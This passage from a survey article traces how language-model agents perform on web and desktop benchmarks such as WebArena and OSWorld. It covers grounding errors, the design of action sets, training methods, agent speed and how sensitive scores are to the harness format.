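| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.7% | 40.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.4% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 64.8% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.0% | 2.6% |

MiniWoB++ barely separates these models. Each score has a standard error of nearly two points, so the top three are indistinguishable on this benchmark. However, GPT-5 solved far more of the office tasks than the other two. The smallest open model reached about 90% of GPT-5's score on MiniWoB++ but less than 4% of its score on WorkArena L2.

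The pattern was the same in April 2026. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.7% on MiniWoB++ and the much lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 74.1%. On an easier set of WorkArena tasks, they were 21 points apart. MiniWoB++ scores still differed widely among very small models. Qwen3.5 scored 11.8% with two billion parameters and 61.1% with four billion, but going from four billion to 27 billion added only another ten points.

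So MiniWoB++ no longer distinguishes between strong models, even though they score well below 100%. Some of that shortfall probably comes from which tasks researchers choose and how they run the test, because GPT-5 is unlikely to be worse at using small web pages than PaLM 2, which averaged 88.0% on Li's 43 tasks about two years earlier.

The collection is still useful, for example to test whether training carries over to new tasks. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) uses 119 of the tasks and keeps 12 of them out of training.

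*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models only screenshots of the pages and had them click by position. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 71.7%, about the same as on the leaderboard, where it worked from text and clicked on elements. GPT-5 scored 52.3%, 19 points below its leaderboard score. The two tests used different harnesses, but a likely reason for GPT-5's drop is poor grounding, the ability to find the right spot to click. On a separate test of this ability, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 85.1% and GPT-5 only 26.4%.

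Good grounding wasn't enough for longer tasks, though. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the highest score on the clicking test, 88.1%, and scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on MiniWoB++, at 53.9%. But on WebArena, where agents carry out longer tasks on working websites built to resemble real ones, it succeeded 15.7% of the time, compared with 34.1% for GPT-5.

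## WebArena and OSWorld: prompted models on realistic websites and desktops

MiniWoB++ pages are tiny and exist only for testing. In July 2023 the WebArena benchmark tested prompted models on working copies of whole websites, and in April 2024 OSWorld tested them on a desktop computer. The best model completed 14% of the tasks in WebArena and 12% in OSWorld, while people completed more than 70% in both. Newer models have far exceeded these scores, which Zhu and Cai cite only as historical results of particular set-ups. The failures are still informative because researchers worked out how many came from the model's reasoning and how many from the way it saw and controlled the computer.

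### WebArena: tasks on copies of real websites

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), from Carnegie Mellon University, tests agents on an online shop with about 90,000 products, a forum like Reddit, a copy of the code-hosting service GitLab and the administration site of an online shop. The researchers filled these sites with data from real websites and added a map, a calculator, a notepad and an offline Wikipedia. The agent starts in the account of a user with an existing history, such as a customer with more than 35 orders. Everything runs on the researchers' own machines, so they can reset it between tests.

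An agent in WebArena can click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, switch tabs and go to a web address. It can specify a click by screen position or by item number, and the first tests used item numbers. For example, "click [1582]" presses the "Add to Cart" button because the accessibility tree lists that button as item 1582. The agent in those tests therefore clicked page elements, as in RCI, but on much larger sites.

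One of the 812 tasks asks for an efficient route around Pittsburgh's art museums, written into a file on GitLab. The agent has to:

1. Find the museums on Wikipedia.
2. Look up their locations on the map and choose an order for the visits.
3. Find the right code repository and add the route to its README, the file that introduces a project.

An automatic check then reads the file and accepts any sequence of actions that produced the right result. Other tasks require an answer in words, which the harness compares with a reference answer, sometimes using GPT-4 as the judge. A few tasks have no solution. For instance, the shop doesn't publish a phone number, so the correct reply to a request for it is "N/A".

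GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, and about half of their failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer, or not finishing the task. GPT-4's prompt included two worked examples, which makes the test few-shot. But each example showed only a single action (reporting a price already on the page, and typing a search into a map), so the model had no example of a whole task to follow.

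An instruction in Zhou and colleagues' first prompt, to answer "N/A" if the model believed a task was impossible, had a surprisingly large effect. With it, GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible and scored 11.70% overall. The published percentages imply that deleting the instruction raised GPT-4's successes on feasible tasks from 67 to 101 out of 776, but lowered the number of impossible tasks it recognised from 28 to 16 out of 36.

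### OSWorld: mouse and keyboard on a desktop

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends testing from websites to a full computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Its 369 tasks use ordinary programs, including the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, the Thunderbird email program, the VLC video player and the GIMP image editor. About a quarter of the tasks need more than one program. The computer is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can restore to an earlier state.

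The model acts by writing short Python scripts for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. "click(300, 540)" clicks 300 pixels from the left of the screen and 540 from the top, and "hotkey('ctrl', 'c')" copies the current selection. The model can also wait, or declare the task finished or impossible.

In the main tests, the prompt had no worked examples, so the models were zero-shot in the ordinary sense. They saw their three most recent observations and actions and could take at most 15 steps.

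In one task, a user practising English with an episode of *Friends* wants the subtitles removed from the video and saved as a separate file. Using only a mouse and keyboard, the agent placed VLC on the left half of the screen and a terminal, the window for text commands, on the right. It then did the main work by typing two terminal commands for ffmpeg, a video-processing tool. The first produced a copy of the video without subtitles, and the second saved the subtitles.

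GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that can read images, failed at the much simpler task of centring a document's title. It selected the wrong words and opened irrelevant menus.

The best result was 12.24%, from GPT-4 reading only the accessibility tree. Computer science students who had not used the software before succeeded 72.36% of the time. Xie and colleagues also tested image-reading models with several kinds of input:

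| Model | Screenshot only | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Screenshot with numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5.26% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.42% | 4.41% | 6.72% |

OSWorld's version of the accessibility tree gives each item's position and size, so a model can calculate where to click instead of judging the position from the screenshot. GPT-4V's score more than doubled when it also received the tree, although its available actions were the same. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score did not improve.

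People did about equally well on every type of task, with success rates between 70% and 75%. GPT-4 succeeded on 21% of the operating-system tasks, many of which suit typed commands, but on less than 4% of the office tasks and 3% of the tasks involving several programs.

### Clicks in the wrong place

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs and found misplaced clicks in more than 75% of them. The comments in the model's code often described the right step, but the coordinates were wrong. A misplaced click could open an unrelated program or a pop-up that the agent couldn't close. In other runs the agent kept clicking near the target until it ran out of steps.

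A failed run with a misplaced click might have failed even if the click had been accurate. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring the effect of such errors with an agent called SeeAct. At each step, GPT-4V looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as clicking "Find Your Truck" on a car-rental site. A separate stage then finds the item on the page.

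GPT-4V attempted 90 tasks on live websites. It completed 51.1% of them (46 tasks) when a person located each item it described, and 37.8% (34 tasks) when it had to choose the item itself from a list of text descriptions. Perfect grounding would therefore have prevented about 12 of the agent's 56 failures, leaving 44 tasks that GPT-4V failed even when a person located the items.

Choosing from a list is easier than giving a position in pixels, so grounding probably accounted for a larger share of the failures on OSWorld. But SeeAct's results suggest that an agent with perfect grounding would still have failed about half the time on ordinary websites. The gap between the two versions was also wider on tasks that needed more actions, as one would expect if a wrong click can make later steps fail.

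### Long pages, repeated actions and unfamiliar programs

Realistic pages contain far more text than MiniWoB++ pages. Zheng and colleagues describe a page with 423 elements whose HTML would take 186,490 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads), while its screenshot took 1,445. Xie and colleagues had to filter OSWorld's accessibility trees heavily because they were so long, and 10% of the filtered trees were still longer than about 6,000 tokens. An agent that sees only the current screen tends to repeat its mistakes. In a small test, GPT-4V did better with a longer text history but not with a longer screenshot history.

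Sometimes the model failed to use information it had been given. In one WebArena run, GPT-4 typed "DMV area" into a search box. Although the updated page showed the words in the box, it kept typing them until it reached the step limit. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training on conversations leads models to respond to the latest message and overlook small differences in their input.

GPT-4 also tended to settle for the first relevant information it found. Asked to name the best-selling product of 2022, it used a list of recent purchases on the shop's home page. The right answer required generating a sales report.

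Other failures came from not knowing the software. An agent in GIMP didn't know which menu controlled brightness, so it tried menus at random until it ran out of steps. On GitLab, copying a single named project was straightforward, but copying all of Facebook's projects required going to the "Users" section, and GPT-4 never went there. Most WebArena tasks come in several versions with different names or dates. Of 61 tasks with multiple versions, GPT-4 solved every version of only four.

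OSWorld's agents were also sensitive to screen layout. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V succeeded about half the time, then moved the windows, shrank them or covered them with other programs. GPT-4V's success rate fell by roughly 60% to 80%.

### Numbered marks on screenshots

The numbered boxes mentioned earlier were one remedy for inaccurate clicking, since they let the model answer with an item's number instead of its position. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) introduced these marks for images in general.

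To draw the boxes on a computer screen, the harness needs each item's position, which usually comes from the page's code or the accessibility tree. Marks therefore don't work everywhere that a plain screenshot does. Like other element clicks, they also can't specify an exact point inside a drawing.

The original paper reported large improvements on ordinary images, but marks worked poorly for SeeAct. On recorded web tasks, GPT-4V got 20.3% of steps right with marks, 39.1% with a text list and 61.9% with a person locating the items. These figures are for new tasks on websites that the dataset's training portion also covers. The three methods ranked the same on new websites. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 errors in which GPT-4V had described the right action but given the wrong mark. In 54, it invented a label for an item that had none, and in the other 46 it found the right box but read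 the wrong number.

In the OSWorld results in the table, three of the four models did better with marks than with a plain screenshot, and GPT-4o did slightly worse. But GPT-4V did no better with marks than with a plain screenshot plus the accessibility tree. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because a desktop has too many items, since every cell in a spreadsheet can get its own box.

Marks were still in use a year later. In *WebGames*, Thomas, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 50 small browser challenges that people find easy. Most models couldn't give exact screen positions, so the researchers drew marks for them. GPT-4o scored 41.2% with marks, and a version of Claude that could click by coordinates scored 35.3%, while people averaged 95.7%. Each model's score has a margin of about seven points, so the test doesn't show which way of clicking was better. Claude also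 lost points for reasons unrelated to aim, such as refusing to tick a box confirming that it was human.

### AgentOccam: the same model with a different set of actions

The comparisons so far mostly change what the model sees. In *AgentOccam* (October 2024), Yang, Liu and colleagues also changed what it could do. They started from WebArena's original agent, ran it on GPT-4-Turbo, and altered its actions and page text one stage at a time. The final agent used no worked examples, no training on the tasks and no second model to check its work.

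| Version (each adds to the one above) | Success rate | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena's agent | 16.5% | 6.2 |
| Fewer actions | 25.9% | 13.3 |
| No scrolling, whole page shown | 31.7% | 12.7 |
| Shorter page text | 37.1% | 12.0 |
| Selected parts of earlier pages | 38.2% | 8.6 |
| Planning commands | 43.1% | 9.0 |

In the first stage, Yang and colleagues removed actions that the model seldom needed or often misused, including hovering, pressing key combinations, switching tabs and going to a typed web address. The original agent had gone to typed addresses 511 times, though it had little information about which address led to which page. The researchers kept clicking, typing and going back, and added commands for taking notes and returning to a home page. They also made stopping with an answer a formal action.

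These changes alone raised the success rate by 9.4 points, or about 76 tasks. This is direct evidence that the set of actions affects the success rate when the model stays the same. The agent's runs became more than twice as long, and it used the extra steps mainly for clicking and typing. So, unlike in the earlier example of buying a shirt, the gain didn't come from needing fewer steps. Having fewer actions to choose from seems to have kept the agent exploring the site productively.

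Removing scrolling helped because the model tended to scroll aimlessly when it couldn't see the link it needed. But the harness then had to supply the whole page at once, which doubled the average amount of text per step. The 5.8-point gain therefore reflects a change in both the actions and the observation. The next stage changed only the text, merging repeated labels and rewriting tables in a compact form. This helped overall but lowered the score on GitLab from 35.0% to 26.7%.

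In the last two stages, the agent kept selected parts of earlier pages and gained two planning commands. The "branch" command starts a new part of the plan, and "prune" abandons a part that isn't working and returns to an earlier one. The model used these commands only 81 times across all 812 tasks, mostly to recover from a failed approach.

With 812 tasks, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so some of the smaller differences, such as the 1.1-point gain from the page history, could be chance. The large gain from removing actions is more reliable because it also appeared with a different model. On a subset of 190 tasks, Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 11.6% to 23.2% at the same stage, and to 33.7% with all the changes.

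The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of changing the actions, because the wording of the prompt changed too. The original WebArena prompt contained two examples and AgentOccam's contained none. Yang and colleagues also corrected mistakes in WebArena's automatic checks, such as one that accepted "Dec 15th" but not "December 15th". They applied the corrected checks to the original agent too, so the corrections don't explain its lower score.

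AgentOccam's short list of actions lets the agent click any item and type into any box, on a forum as well as in a shop, unlike WebShop's custom commands. Yang and colleagues also tested the agent with SteP, a set of strategies other researchers had written for WebArena's tasks. SteP helped on the shopping site but lowered the overall score from 43.1% to 41.1%. In one forum task, its advice to open the alphabetical list of forums repeatedly led the agent away from the right page.

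The shorter list puts some content out of the agent's reach, because many shops load more products only when the user scrolls and some menus open only when the pointer hovers over them. Yang and colleagues accept that a model trained to scroll might do better if allowed to. Their experiments did not test coordinate clicks, since every version of the agent chose items by number.

### What an OSWorld score measures

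An agent with a keyboard can open a terminal, as the subtitle task showed, so a high score on OSWorld doesn't necessarily mean a model is good with a mouse. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, went through 361 tasks in a version of the benchmark from after July 2025, leaving out eight that involve Google Drive. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts.

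One of these tasks is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a short script can edit the file directly, and OSWorld's check accepts the result. Some models used scripts this way even though they had no tool for running code. In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet installed two Python data-handling packages to organise contact details in a spreadsheet.

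Epoch AI found that working out what an instruction meant was often the hardest part of a task, so a model can fail even if it knows the program perfectly. One instruction is to "align" the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was ambiguous. On another slide, several text boxes form a group, so it's also unclear which one counts as the first.

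About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, a rate that Epoch AI considers typical of AI benchmarks. Some checks are too strict or have the wrong answer, while others are too lax. In one lax check, a user whose spreadsheet cells are too big asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit", but the check accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

The tasks have also changed. About 10% depend on live websites, which can become easier or harder to use at any time. In July 2025 OSWorld's developers revised most of the instructions and checks, and they have since changed the instructions for another 10% of the tasks. If a correction makes an impossible task possible, scores can rise without any improvement in the models. Scores had reached almost 70% by the time of Epoch AI's review, which nevertheless attributes much of the rise since 2024 to models becoming better at using computers.

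## Claude and OpenAI models trained to work from screenshots

In OSWorld, GPT-4V wrote its clicks as ordinary text, but the coordinates were often wrong. Starting in October 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI released general-purpose models trained to read screens and give accurate positions. GPT-4V had completed about 5% of OSWorld's tasks from screenshots alone. By August 2026, the best model trained this way completed 86% of the tasks in a revised version.

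### Claude's first computer-use tool

Anthropic added computer use to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As Anthropic explains in *Developing a computer use model*, Claude looks at a screenshot and counts how many pixels across and down it has to move the pointer. Training it to count accurately was critical because models without this skill have difficulty giving mouse commands, much as models often have difficulty counting the As in "banana".

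The actions in Anthropic's computer use tool aren't specific to any one program. *Computer use*, an Anthropic documentation page from the time of the Claude 4 models, lists taking a screenshot, moving the pointer, clicking, dragging, typing and using keyboard shortcuts. When the tool launched, Claude could not yet drag or zoom.

Anthropic trained Claude to use a computer with only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training for safety reasons. The skill generalised faster than the researchers expected. Claude could turn a written request into a series of steps and would retry a task after meeting an obstacle.

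Practising on a simple program like a calculator teaches a model very little about email or spreadsheets. Claude probably knew about those from its general training and learned how to point and click from the simple programs. That would be good evidence that a model can operate software it hasn't practised on. But Anthropic didn't publish a comparison of Claude's performance on programs it had and hadn't practised on, so it's unclear how well the skill carried over.

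Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, and the next-best model working from screenshots scored 7.7%. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* specifies that Claude received only screenshots. Claude still beat the 12.24% that GPT-4 had reached by reading the accessibility tree.

Claude was also slow and made odd mistakes. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic warned that Claude saw the screen as a "flipbook" of separate images, so it could miss brief notifications.

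### OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent

In January 2025 OpenAI released an agent that combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. It looks at current and past screenshots, reasons in writing about the next step, and then clicks, scrolls or types. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports success rates of 38.1% on OSWorld, where the previous best was 22.0%, and 58.1% on WebArena. The previous best results on WebArena were 36.2% for an agent using a screen, mouse and keyboard and 57.1% for a specialised web agent.

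GPT-4o had scored 5.03% on OSWorld, also working from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. Some of the increase to 38.1% came from longer runs, because GPT-4o had only 15 steps per task and OpenAI found that its new agent did better with more steps. But Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the benchmark's official results, lists the new agent at 26.0% with the same 15-step limit. Although the tasks had changed somewhat by then, most of the gain probably came from training.

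According to OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), the agent had no commands for moving between web pages, so it had to use the browser's address bar and back button. For OSWorld, OpenAI moved the dock, the strip of program icons, from the left side of the screen to the right because this improved performance. Screen layout evidently still affected performance, as it had for GPT-4V.

OpenAI also published small trials of the agent in Operator, its product for web tasks, with ten attempts at each request. The agent created a shopping list in a to-do app all ten times. It found a suitable London concert hall eight times when the prompt gave exact hours and suggested checking the site's filters, but only three times without those hints. It succeeded four times in an unfamiliar online text editor. OpenAI attributes the failures partly to imprecise text editing and partly to the agent's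 lack of training on similar interfaces.

### How developers train a model to use a screen

*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) divides the field's progress since 2024 into three phases: learning to locate items on a screen, training with reinforcement learning in many software environments, and getting faster.

Software can produce the training examples for the first phase automatically, because the page's code gives the position of each button. A program takes a screenshot, looks up the position of the "Save" button, and stores the question "Where is Save?" with the answer "(412, 88)". After enough of these examples, the model can find buttons from the screenshot alone.

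The model writes the two coordinates of a click as ordinary text. It doesn't need numbered marks on the screenshot or a second model to find the item to click.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements give only an outline of their training. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a fuller recipe for a family of open models built on Qwen3.5:

1. The model learns from examples of locating items and from recordings of completed tasks. The recordings contain more than four million steps in dozens of applications.
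2. It learns from a smaller set of long, complete workflows whose results passed an automatic check.
3. It practises on desktop and web tasks and learns from its own successes and failures through reinforcement learning.

Each practice task needs a request, a computer with the right programs and files, and a way to check the result. In one example, the agent receives a workbook of invoices and has to export a PDF that highlights the overdue ones. The check then inspects the saved PDF.

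As with GiGPO on WebShop, training compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is, before any rescaling,

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for the group. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The NorthCUA team therefore chose tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

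To collect demonstrations of harder tasks, the team saved the computer's state when an attempt reached a verified milestone, then started later attempts from that state to try different ways of finishing.

On the desktop, NorthCUA works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. On the web it also receives DOM information and can click page elements, so its web scores don't measure screenshot control alone.

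### Scores on OSWorld-Verified

OSWorld-Verified is the revised version of OSWorld. Yutori's leaderboard has a separate list for models that use neither an accessibility tree nor code. These are some of the leading results from that list, with OpenAI's first agent for comparison.

| Date of result | Model | Success rate | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 31.3% | 50 |
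| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% | 50 |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 100 |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 100 |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | 100 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 |

OpenAI's agent scored lower here than the 38.1% in its announcement, possibly because of the revised tasks or a different set-up. Part of the later rise in scores comes from longer runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. OpenAI's older agent did no better with more than 50 steps.

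Specialised training could matter more than general ability. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, scored 23.0% in 100 steps in July 2025. DART-GUI-7B, a small model trained specifically to use screens, later scored 40.5% in 30 steps.

The human baseline of about 72% comes from newcomers to the software, so a higher score doesn't mean that a model is better than an experienced user. FoxxeLabs' *GPT-5.4 Becomes First AI to Surpass Human Computer Control Performance* reports that GPT-5.4 was the first to pass this baseline, with 75.0% in March 2026. That can be true only of single models, because Yutori's full list includes a system from the company Simular that reached 72.6% in December 2025. That system made ten attempts at each task and selected among them, and it also used code.

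Scores have risen more slowly since the middle of 2026. R&D World (2026) collected the scores that developers had reported for their own models by June: 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. With about 360 tasks, a score of 86% has a standard error of nearly two points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. The faulty tasks that Epoch AI found also leave little room for improvement.

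### OSWorld 2.0: workflows that take people over an hour

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks drawn from everyday and professional work, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. An agent may have to combine information from several places, notice something that changes while it is working, or infer a fact that isn't on the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark.

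In the first tests, Claude Opus 4.8 did best but completed only 20.6% of the tasks within 500 steps. GPT-5.5 used far fewer tokens and levelled off at about 13%. With credit for partly finished work, Claude scored 54.8%. An agent that meets nine of a task's ten requirements can earn most of the partial credit, although the task counts as incomplete.

The agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through a task, guessed instead of asking the user, and finished without checking their work. These errors, rather than basic control of the screen, were now the main problem.

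The length of the tasks could account for much of the drop. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified. If its chance of success fell by the same proportion with every 30 calls, then over 318 calls it would be

$$0.834^{318/30} \approx 0.15$$

or about 15%, somewhat below the actual 20.6%. This is only a rough estimate, because it treats errors as independent and the call counts come from Opus 4.7.

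Scores rose again within months. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 72.6% for that model and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. These scores include partial credit and cover only the tasks that work offline, so they can't be compared with the 20.6%. They are more comparable to Opus 4.8's 54.8%, although the set of tasks differs.

GPT-6 Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding items on a screen. It scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating small items in professional software, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

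OpenAI claims further progress in computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). It groups Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, with its computer-use results. GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3% on this test. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in.

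### Speed

An agent that succeeds may still be too slow or expensive to be useful. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that worked from screenshots with a keyboard and mouse on identical virtual machines. To save time and money, it used 50 OSWorld tasks that ranked agents in almost the same order as a larger set of 295. The scores below include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

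| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 seconds |

Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra's best score at 11 cents per task instead of 71. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra was clearly ahead, scoring 76.9% at about 21 minutes per task. OpenAI had used a simulation and a somewhat different set of tasks to estimate roughly 40 minutes for a similar score.

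An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so it can work faster if the model sends several actions in one reply. For example, it can click a box, type a name and press Enter without looking at the screen in between. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per reply, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

Lower reasoning effort can also make an agent slower. At low effort, Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task and scored 33.6%. At medium effort, it wrote more than twice as much text but took 268 seconds and scored 57.6%. At low effort, it repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations, and needed 56 steps instead of about 33.

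Faster screenshots didn't help either. A harness normally takes two or three seconds to carry out an action and return the next screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues cut this delay to less than 30 milliseconds, but GPT-6 Astra's average time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. The screenshot often arrived before the program had reacted. In one run, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested another 5.8 seconds later. A short wait would have been enough for the window to appear, but the researchers found that current models don't adjust their waiting well. These models haven't trained with screens that respond at different speeds.

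### The same mouse and keyboard, offered in three ways

A click can also reach the harness in different formats. In November 2026, Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, tested eight models on 55 OSWorld tasks with three versions of mouse and keyboard control:

- **Separate tools.** The model has one function for clicking, another for dragging, another for typing and so on. It gives positions in pixels.
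- **One tool.** The model uses a single "computer_use" function and names the action inside it. It gives positions on a scale from 0 to 999, whatever the size of the screen.
- **Code.** The model writes short Python programs that move the mouse and press keys. One program can contain several actions or a loop.

All three formats can produce the same clicks and key presses, but scores differed widely between them. In one comparison, Kimi K3 scored 87.7% with separate tools and 32.7% with one tool, while Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 28.9% with separate tools and 81.6% with one.

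A click can miss its target by hundreds of pixels if the model and the harness use different coordinate scales. The centre of a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen is at (960, 540) in pixels but about (500, 500) on the scale from 0 to 999. If a model trained on the second scale sends "500, 500" to a harness that uses pixels, the click lands 460 pixels too far left. Zhao and colleagues changed the scale and the form of the functions together, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

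Many runs failed before the first click. In one task, Qwen3.8 Flash Next had to add an audio file to a presentation. It finished in 13 replies with one tool, but with separate tools it wrote "x=[780], y=[126]", and the harness rejected the square brackets. The harness repeated the request twice without explaining the error, the model made invalid calls again, and the run ended with a score of zero.

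In a further test, the harness told the model what was wrong with its invalid replies. When its first reply was invalid, the model produced a valid action within three tries in 98.7% of cases, so it could evidently learn the format from an error message. It also completed the audio task this way, but only 54% of the runs with a corrected reply earned full credit.

Zhao and colleagues then varied other parts of the harness as well, including the syntax of the model's replies, the number of past screenshots and the image size. This produced 126 combinations. They summarise the scores $s_h$ on each task in a "Harness Index", which they then average over the tasks:

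$$\text{HI} = 100 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{126}\sum_{h=1}^{126}(100 - s_h)^2}$$

The index penalises uneven results. A model that scores 50 with every harness gets 50, but one that scores 100 with half of them and zero with the rest gets only 29.

| Model | Average score | Worst and best harness | Harness Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.3% | 58.0% to 94.4% | 73.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.6% | 14.3% to 94.1% | 57.3 |
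| Kimi K3 | 58.3% | 3.8% to 95.9% | 38.2 |

Kimi K3 had the highest score with its best harness but did poorly with many others. GPT-6 Astra's scores varied much less across harnesses, though it still lost about 11 points when the harness replaced its full history with short descriptions of past actions.

A harness can help a model at one level of reasoning effort and hurt it at another. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna directly and through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex raised the model's score from 61.8% to 75.6% at low effort but lowered it from 75.6% to 67.6% at medium effort.

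Developers can reduce the problem by training on several formats. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8 27B on about 300,000 steps, a tenth of which covered more than one harness, and its average score rose from 63.2% to 68.3%. They tested it on the same 55 tasks and 126 combinations as before and did not check whether it could handle a completely new format.

Models may also work better with familiar image sizes. In *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, Anthropic recommends starting with screenshots of 1280 by 720 pixels, partly because the models have seen that size in training.

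### What "zero-shot" now means

These models can now often complete a task from a written request alone. This is zero-shot only in the sense that the prompt contains no demonstration, because the developers have trained the models extensively to find buttons, use programs and finish workflows.

It's harder to tell whether the models were trained on the specific tasks in a test. OSWorld has been public since 2024 and uses common programs. A developer could leave out OSWorld's own tasks and still train a model on similar tasks in the same programs. A high score would then show that the model can handle new requests in familiar software, which is a broader skill than CC-Net's but still depends on training with that software.

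In a more demanding test, Aggarwal and Welleck wrote new programs for four competitions at a computer-vision conference and had Gemini models operate them with a mouse and keyboard. In two competitions, the agent had to find its way through a building. In the other two, it had to mark part of a 3D scan and outline moving objects in a video. The same agent, with the same general instructions and no tuning for any of the competitions, placed first, second, third and sixth.

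The agent had not practised with these programs, so the result is good evidence that skill with a mouse and keyboard carries over to new software. But Aggarwal and Welleck designed the programs for such an agent and gave it instructions for using them. In two of the programs, specialised image models also did the detailed outlining after the agent clicked on an object. An old accounting program with a confusing menu might be a harder test.

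Kim and colleagues were right that an agent needs general actions to handle general computer tasks, and current models can use such actions in programs that nobody prepared for them. How well a model could do this zero-shot, with only general training, is still an open question. GPT-4V's 5% on OSWorld is better evidence on this than Claude Fable 5's 86%, but GPT-4V was also a much weaker model in other ways. To find out how much of the difference comes from screen training, researchers would need to compare two equally capable models, only one of which had learned to use a computer.

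## The same tasks done through the screen, through commands and through both

AgentOccam changed an agent's list of actions, but every version still clicked on page elements. Other researchers kept the tasks the same and let the agent use commands instead of the screen. In experiments from 2024 and 2025, agents with commands did much better. Models have since become far better at using a mouse, and the result of the comparison now depends largely on which commands the agent has.

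### Browsing a website or calling its API

Many websites have an API as well as pages to click through. Song, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Browsing*, ran GPT-4o on the WebArena tasks in three ways:

- The browsing agent read each page's accessibility tree and clicked on page elements.
- The API agent wrote short Python programs that called the site's API, and never opened a page.
- The combined agent could do either at every step.

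In one task, agents had to count the commits (saved sets of changes) that the user SaptakS made to a project on GitLab. The browsing agent found the list of commits and scrolled through it until its 15 steps ran out, then answered zero. The API agent requested the list and counted the matching entries in three lines of code.

| Site | Quality of API | Browsing | API | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
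| GitLab | Good | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
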